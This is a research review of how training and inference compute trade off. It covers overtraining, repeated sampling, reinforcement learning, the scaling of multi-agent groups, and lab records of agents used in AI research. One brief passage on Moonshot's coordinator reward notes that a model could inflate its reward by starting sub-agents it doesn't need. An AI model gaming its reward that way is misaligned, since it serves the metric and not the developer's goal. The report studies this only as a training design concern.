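With both budgets fixed, halving N doubles the training data as well as the number of attempts. Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula for a model's error with a term for attempts:

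L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

As before, E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and so are G and γ. A smaller N raises the second term but lowers the last two. The attempts term therefore shifts the optimum toward smaller models.

Roberts and colleagues also built a second formula that predicts coverage directly. It models how q varies from problem to problem, because putting a model's average accuracy into the repeated-sampling formula can overstate coverage. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%. The repeated-sampling formula would predict that it solves 99.9% of the problems in ten attempts, when it would still solve only half. Both formulas supported heavy overtraining, the second more strongly than the first.

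To test the forecasts, the researchers trained 21 overtrained models and compared them with conventional ones at the same training and inference compute. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters. The budgets allowed it about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts at each problem. The best conventional model had 455 million parameters, with 21 tokens per parameter and about two attempts. The overtrained model solved 49.9% of the problems, compared with 27.3% for the conventional one.

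The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although both kinds of model did very badly on some. On one set of easy science questions, the overtrained models scored 0.14% and the others 0.07%. Further training on three of the tasks raised the scores and widened the overtrained models' lead in percentage points, although the optimal amount of overtraining under the formulas was then somewhat lower. When fitted only to the 85 conventional models, the first formula predicted the overtrained models' performance with an error of 2.8%, and the second with an error of 8.4%.

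These results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect verifier. The models were also small, and the tasks were simple enough that they had some chance of success. A small model's advantage could disappear on problems where its q is zero.

Developers already overtrain models to make them cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2-9B on 8 trillion, about 890 per parameter. These ratios are about 14 and 44 times the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, though Roberts and colleagues mistakenly describe the 290 and 890 themselves as multiples of the recommended ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that models have been shrinking by 42% a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla formula recommends for their training compute.

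How far overtraining can go is uncertain. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, including one with 150 million parameters on 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found no point at which more data stopped helping, though it helped less than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary training runs. MIRI cites research that found a minimum model size for learning rare and complex tasks. In smaller models, common tasks take up all the capacity, and no amount of extra data helps the model learn the rare and complex ones. If this is right, overtraining a small model could improve its average performance while leaving it unable to solve the hardest problems.

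### Tokens needed for the same score

Newer models can reason at length before answering, so researchers can compare training compute with the number of tokens a model writes. MIRI made this comparison in August 2026 using published results on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It grouped models by estimated training compute, averaged the top scores in each group at different token budgets, and found the budget at which each group's average reached 70%.

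The group with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and the other needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

Even 1.16 is probably too high for c, because each token from a larger model takes more compute. If the better models had 3.2 times as many active parameters, as the 20-token rule implies, the gap in inference compute would be only 4.6-fold, and c would be about 0.7. The true adjustment is unknown because developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models. MIRI also had to estimate training compute for most of the models, and the groups mix models from different developers and dates.

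Each row of the table gives measured amounts of training and inference compute, in orders of magnitude, that can replace each other. Pruning, in the fifth row, removes a model's least important weights and then retrains it, usually several times. The model then takes less compute to run but more to train.

| Source | Method and task | Training | Inference | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Tree search in Hex | 1 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
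| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tree search in Hex, weak to strong play | 1 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 1.1 | 1.6 to 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated sampling of code, unlimited tests | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated sampling of code, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Pruning image models | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Overtraining language models | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
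| MIRI | Longer reasoning on science questions | 1 | 1.16 (tokens) | 1.2, or about 0.7 after adjusting for model size |

Most of these values are close to 1, so Epoch AI's round figure is reasonable within the measured ranges. But apart from repeated sampling with unlimited tests, no method in the table replaces more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found that combining two methods could extend the trade to two or three orders of magnitude if the methods worked differently. For example, tree search and overtraining combined well in Hex, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected little from combining overtraining with pruning, since both make the model smaller.

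In MIRI's data, scores also leveled off once reasoning passed a certain number of tokens, for models from every half-year period. That number was generally higher for newer models. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids mixing models of different ages. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. On those tasks, training and inference compute each make the other more valuable instead of simply replacing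 it.

### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

Reinforcement learning uses training compute to raise q directly. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can score the model's attempts. If q is zero on a problem, no attempt earns a reward, and the model can't learn from that problem directly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that such methods make no progress when the original model produces no correct answers. It describes the wider debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills as unresolved.

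Researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning by giving it many attempts at each problem. If the training only makes rare successes common, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the original should catch up as the number of attempts grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern and set off the current debate. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning often improved results with one attempt but did not increase the share of problems solved with many, and sometimes reduced it.

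Two papers from late 2026 suggest that training can improve a model's single-attempt results without increasing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small mathematics model solved 29 school problems after training that it had got wrong before. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence by itself because it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test.

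In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated how reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

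The mixture also kept more of the original model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, although it had to run both models at every step. Reinforcement learning makes each copy more reliable but also makes the copies more alike, so a developer gains less from adding more of them.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that models can learn to solve problems beyond the original model's reach if training follows a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty. Practice on easier problems could raise q on harder ones until the model starts to earn rewards there too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the original model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from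 Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

*KARL* (2026), a report on training models to search for information, makes a similar claim. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, one attempt by the trained model matched the best of eight by the original model, and the better of two beat the original's best of 16. *KARL* takes this as evidence that the model learned to solve new problems. But the same pattern would appear if training had only multiplied small success rates by about eight. A model with a success rate q of 1% on a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so the original model may have been able to solve many of the problems that looked impossible for it.

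## Experiments with many agents on one task

In repeated sampling, each copy works on the whole problem without any information from the other attempts. Copies can also work together as a group of agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and using the results to choose its next step. A group of agents can split a task into parts, exchange findings and combine their work into one result.

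Splitting a task keeps each agent's context short. Suppose a task has five independent parts that take L tokens each. A single agent doing them in order still has the first four in its context when it starts the fifth. Because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, the agent compares about (5L)²/2 = 12.5L² pairs of tokens. Five agents with separate contexts compare 5 × L²/2 = 2.5L² pairs. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points to a similar reduction in key-value cache memory.

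The drawback is that an agent's findings are at first available only to that agent. The others get them through messages, which use tokens when they are written and again each time an agent reads them. If every agent sends one message to each of the others, a group of 10 has 90 messages to read and a group of 1,000 has 999,000. Messages also leave out detail, and a mistake by one agent can spread to the others' work.

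### Ways to organise a group

Researchers have tried several ways of organizing agents. In an independent group, each agent works alone and a final step joins the outputs without checking them. In a centralized group, a coordinator divides the task, assigns the parts to workers, and checks and combines their results. In a debate, the agents see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they settle on one answer. A hybrid group has a coordinator but also lets the workers exchange messages.

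Agents can also organise themselves around a shared workspace. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft in which no agent is in charge. Each agent reads what the others have done, claims a piece of work, does it, tests it, merges it into a common code repository and starts again. Agents can message one another to settle overlapping claims, and they post short notes on a shared board about what they have learned, including approaches that failed.

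Most notes are limited to 100 characters, or about 25 tokens. If each of 1,024 workers posts one note, every worker has about 26,000 tokens to read, and the group reads about 26 million. Ten notes from each worker would nearly fill the 272,000 tokens a worker can take in. The board's standard view therefore shows only the latest 2,000 entries.

### Dividing the same budget among more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with independent, centralized, debating and hybrid groups. The researchers, mostly at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. Groups and single agents had the same tools and the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member of a larger group had fewer tokens. The experiment measures the effect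 of dividing the same compute among more agents, so it doesn't show any benefit from adding compute.

The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of group.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
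| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all groups and tasks was −0.3%. The small differences in the table mean little, especially for command-line tasks and software issues, where each combination had only 20 problems.

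Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at the company's operations. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a centralized group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens that the group needed for reasoning.

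Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Debating groups took 26.1, centralized groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a group more than tripled it. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning.

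Independent groups also had no way to catch a member's mistake before it reached the final answer. They failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents. Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralized groups. Those figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not ratios of failure rates.

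The benefit of more agents appeared to shrink as single agents got better. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations, in which the effect of a larger group is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents make the result worse. If this is right, training a better model reduces the benefit of dividing the same task among more copies.

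The evidence for this finding is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust. The coefficient that passed their strictest test shows only that tasks on which single agents do well are also easier for groups. The coefficient that measures the shrinking benefit, −0.236, did not pass once they allowed for the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

### Giving a larger group more compute

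A developer with more compute can use more of it on each task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the research and starts several sub-agents, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the group scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran one search at a time and failed.

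Groups of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about four times as many, so a group used roughly 3.75 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic believes groups work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens for the task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent can't easily use as many tokens as a group because its context fills up.

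Early versions wasted much of this extra compute by starting as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, two sub-agents investigated the same current supply chains while a third looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding rules to the prompt, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. They still considered most coding tasks a poor fit because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel.

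Zhan and colleagues tested much larger groups on coding in 2026. In ProgramBench, agents get a finished program that they can run but can't read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They have six hours and no internet access, and hidden tests check the result. The study used the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 programs, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. Every worker ran GPT-5.6-sol with the same prompt, except for the worker's identification number.

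A single agent passed an average of 19.31% of the tests. Groups of 8 passed 20.68%, groups of 32 passed 26.52% and groups of 128 passed 28.78%. On pandoc alone, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024.

Zhan and colleagues held the time limit fixed, so larger groups used far more compute. They started the agents one by one, 30 seconds apart in the first hour and 3 seconds apart after that. Adding up the time each agent was available gives a group of 128 about 117 times as many agent-hours as a single agent, and a group of 1,024 about 800 times as many. The group of 128 had an average score 1.5 times as high as the single agent's.

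Smaller experiments also found that coordination becomes harder as groups grow. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to process one another's requests to complete tasks. Going from 10 to 20 agents increased the total tasks completed for most models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's fell from 95.4% to 46.8%. Agents in the larger groups struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time.

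*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. In larger groups, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. This is compatible with the gains that Zhan and colleagues found with 1,024 agents. A developer who pays by the token may want a group of eight, while one with a deadline and spare chips may want a much larger group.

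### Faster work and harder problems

In an October 2026 essay on large groups of agents, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that they are useful mainly for speed and help much less with harder problems. The gains in speed are clear. Anthropic reports that running sub-agents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after 30 minutes, when only about 60 of them had started. Reaching 30% took 32 agents an hour and 8 agents an hour and a half, while a single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Going from 8 agents to 128 cut the time by about two-thirds, although these times are approximate because Zhan and colleagues measured progress only at intervals.

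Higher final scores are harder to interpret. Pandoc converts between many document formats, and much of the work of rebuilding it is adding separate features. A group can add more of them in six hours, but a single agent might add the same features given several weeks. Zhan and colleagues did not test this. The question about board members is similar, since it is difficult because it requires many searches, each of which is easy.

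The evidence for using many agents is less favorable on problems that need one long chain of reasoning. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance usually rose to a peak and then fell as the number of agents increased. In abstract algebra and formal logic, it fell from the start. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight, which the paper attributes to redundant information and inconsistent lines of reasoning.

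Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger groups points to gains that are logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic gains, each doubling of the group adds the same number of points. On pandoc, each doubling added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points from there to 1,024, so the gains were weaker than logarithmic. However, the tests that remain unsolved may also be harder, so each additional point may take more work. Around 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a much harder problem, the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but we can't tell from that run alone how a smaller group would have done.

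### A better model or more agents

Few experiments vary both the model and the number of agents. In a statistical model fitted by Kim and colleagues, the predicted success rate rose by 12.6 percentage points when the AI model's score on a general capability index rose by one standard deviation. It rose by 4.0 points when the logarithm of group size rose by one standard deviation, but the 95% interval ran from −7.4 to 15.5, so the data show no clear benefit from larger groups. The comparison covers groups of up to four agents on a fixed budget, and the benefit from better models became less certain once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

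Kim and colleagues also tried one to nine agents with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a higher score, but it peaked with fewer agents in debates and gained little beyond five in centralized groups. The weaker model therefore kept improving up to a larger number of copies, as one would expect if copies make up for some of what a model lacks.

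Anthropic reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, but it does not say how much larger. This comparison between a new model and extra inference compute can't give a value for c, because Anthropic does not say how much more compute it used to train Sonnet 4, and some of the gain may have come from better training methods.

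A developer can also use a better model for only some roles. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes experiments with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Making the more capable GPT-5.4 the decision-maker significantly improved the results, and the choice of decision-maker mattered as much as the number of agents. Kim and colleagues found that in centralized groups the workers' capability mattered more than the coordinator's. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator directing strong workers succeeded on 42% of web research tasks, compared with 32% when all agents were strong.

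*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that the number of tokens used per task rose with group size for every model tested, and rose more steeply for larger models.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same chance of giving each possible answer to a question. Their answers differ only because the software picks each token partly at random. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, it will usually win a vote however many copies take part.

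Suppose 101 people answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. Now replace them with 101 copies of a model that is also right 60% of the time on average, but is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. The majority is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones. The group's accuracy is therefore about 67%, only 7 percentage points better than one copy's.

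A standard formula from statistics expresses this as an effective number of votes. The average of N independent votes has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, which is the same as for

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As N grows, N_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is the variance of the success rate across questions, 0.08, divided by the variance of a single vote, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This gives a third, so the limit is three votes, and the 101 copies are worth 2.9. Three independent people who are each right 60% of the time would reach 65% by majority vote, close to the copies' 67%.

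In this example, training can do something extra copies can't: make the right answer to the hard questions the most common one, so that it wins the vote. If training raises the chance of success on those questions from 20% to 60%, a single copy's average accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, but the accuracy of 101 copies voting together rises from 67% to about 99%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured effective group size in debates among up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others'. Based on the variety of final answers, large groups had an effective size of at most about 1.2 copies on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic word problems. Agreement lowers this measure whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so a low number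 isn't always a sign of failure. But in arithmetic, the researchers also found a fixed limit on effective group size when they looked only at whether answers were right or wrong.

On one set of multiple-choice questions, the copies already agreed almost completely before the debate began. In arithmetic, the debate brought them together, raising a measure of their agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this by assuming that a copy with a minority answer has a fixed chance, α, of switching each time it sees a peer with the most common answer. If it sees k peers in each of t rounds, the share of disagreement that remains is roughly

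(1 − α)^(kt)

If α is 10%, two rounds with nine peers remove about 85% of the disagreement. Adding peers has the same effect as adding rounds, which the experiments roughly confirmed. A longer debate adds little new information once most copies agree, even if they agree on a mistake.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether debate helps because copies learn from one another's arguments. They had some copies reread only their own answers and showed other copies answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 10% to about 26% with debate and 28% when copies reread their own work. The unrelated answers produced almost the same variety of answers as rereading did. Most of the improvement therefore came from reconsidering the problem. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective copy.

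More capable models could gain even less from extra copies. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has over four times as many parameters, the limit was between 1.0 and 1.3 on all three sets of questions. Better models agree more often, partly because they are right more often.

Using different models raised the limit. Groups with equal numbers of copies from three model families were worth up to 1.9 copies on one set of multiple-choice questions, 1.8 on the other and 2.9 in arithmetic. NTT Research also found that groups of eight did better with a mixture of models than with copies of one. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue on related grounds that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of agents that think differently than from a single superintelligent agent. However, a developer can't get this variety just by running more copies, because each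 extra model has its own weights and someone has to pay for another training run.

Mixing models doesn't always help, because a weaker model makes more mistakes as well as different ones. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on web research. Centralized groups of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model, while mixed debates scored 2.0 points higher.

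These limits matter less when copies build different parts of a program than when they answer the same question, because the group doesn't need them to disagree. Even identical copies can notice different things if they have been working on different parts. When Zhan and colleagues' agents rebuilt the programming language PHP, several approved a faulty contribution before another found a case where it failed. The agent that wrote it then fixed it, and the others reviewed it again.

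### Training agents to cooperate

Most of these groups cooperate by following instructions in a prompt. Epoch AI argues that developers will replace such prompts with training, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Users once had to ask a model to "think step by step", but later models learned to do it unprompted. Trained agents could decide how many sub-agents to start, how to divide the work and what to do when two of them edit the same file. Epoch AI believes that most economically important tasks can be divided this way, but calls the exact share an open question.

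The Chinese company Moonshot has trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the coordinator's reward as

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The first term rewards success on the task. The second rewards finishing faster than an agent doing the steps in order, and the third rewards getting every sub-agent to finish. The last two encourage the model to try parallel work early in training. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by starting sub-agents it doesn't need. The company's public description leaves out details other researchers would need to repeat the work, including tests of how much each part of the method contributes.

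Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute tried another way for agents to learn to coordinate. In their system, Economy of Minds, agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that the agents gradually took on specialized roles and that, with experience, the groups improved at mathematics, finance, scientific research and chip design.

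Groups of agents can coordinate well with prompting alone, which makes it harder for trained groups to outperform them. Zhan and colleagues' workers had no special training, yet some of the 1,024 agents rebuilding pandoc specialized in merging the others' code. A worker with finished code would contact several of these specialists, hand the code to the first to respond and cancel the other requests. Still, Anthropic says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that it is very uncertain about how interactions between agents will develop at scale.

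Training agents to cooperate also uses training compute, and it makes each extra copy more useful, so a developer that runs large groups of agents has more reason to do it. But cooperation training would not by itself remove the mistakes that copies share, since they would still have the same weights.

Groups of agents can improve without changes to their models' weights if they keep a memory of earlier work. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, agents with such a memory did better as they completed more tasks, and larger groups generally did better than smaller ones. But a group of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook a group of seven after about the fifth task.

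## What deployed systems and laboratory records show

The largest group in the controlled experiments was 1,024 agents working to rebuild an existing program. Developers have run larger groups on problems nobody had solved, and have published figures on how their own researchers use AI. These records cover work closer to what recursive self-improvement would require. But a developer may add copies, switch to a better model and buy more chips within the same few months, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed.

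### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, selected by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how agents running an unreleased model found the proof.

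On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and several other problems. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

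Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years. The true figure is probably lower because some agents joined late. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, which would be 13 million per agent, or 41 a second if every agent ran the whole time. The agents communicated sparingly. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, while it would have taken 100 million for each agent to write once to every other.

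OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

That is very little compared with the compute used for training. The compute that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate 60 trillion under the 3D rule, and 130 billion is about 0.2% of that. OpenAI has not published how much training data it used, and the rule leaves out the text that agents read. Still, a developer with enough compute to train such a model could do many runs of this size.

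### Whether the model or the numbers mattered

Two further runs would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the number of agents. One would use 100 agents with the new model on the same problem, and the other would use 10,000 agents with GPT-6 Astra or an older model. OpenAI reports neither. It also made other changes along the way, switching the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available and having staff use Codex, its coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

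Suppose, to simplify, that every agent-hour had the same small, independent chance of producing the proof, and that the proof would typically take 880,000 agent-hours. Then 100 agents would have needed about a year, so running 10,000 saved time but didn't make the problem solvable. A weaker model with a tenth of the chance per hour would have needed 100,000 agents to finish as quickly, while one with no chance would have failed with any number of agents. We can't tell from this run which of these would be true of a weaker model.

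The new model didn't always need thousands of copies. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of what Navier–Stokes took, though OpenAI had chosen Euler as an easier problem.

Some evidence also suggests that the model mattered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a better model, according to a summary in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This evidence would be stronger if the earlier models had also been run as thousands of agents for several days.

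### Agents in OpenAI's own research

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. AI research is a more direct test for recursive self-improvement, and the number of copies working on it has grown very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, a ratio that had passed one only in June. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise in agent output for the typical research employee since December.

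The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median at $2,400 a day in October, four times the August figure, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by then more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% at least 16.

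Research has sped up far less than the hundredfold increase in agent output would suggest. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. iXBT reports that on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. However, the two estimates cover different periods and models, and much of the growth in agent use came too late to affect models that OpenAI had already trained.

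One reason is that the agents still fail often. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

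Naam took a more sceptical view of the earlier data, which ran to July. Agents completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help, and their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks in a standard set of coding tasks. Naam concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder for agents than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledged that the tasks are not directly comparable.

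Running more copies could make up for some of these failures. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 84% of the time. But someone has to identify a successful attempt, and a researcher already supervising 16 agents has little time to check three attempts at each task.

Better models may also be why researchers run so many copies. OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's spending rising from about $150 a day in early July to around $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model made extra copies more valuable, as the formula output ∝ I × T^c predicts.

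In the November update's survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff. Researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex.

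### Anthropic's records

The amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce has also grown faster than the company believes their productivity has. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

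These figures combine the effects of better models, longer sessions and more agents. Anthropic's repeated tests are better evidence about the models themselves. The company gives each new model the same kind of task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

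Anthropic does not report how well Opus 4 would have done with many more attempts. That would be a fair test of whether more copies could have closed the gap, since a program's speed is easy to measure.

A second test measured judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and the later Mythos Preview won 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

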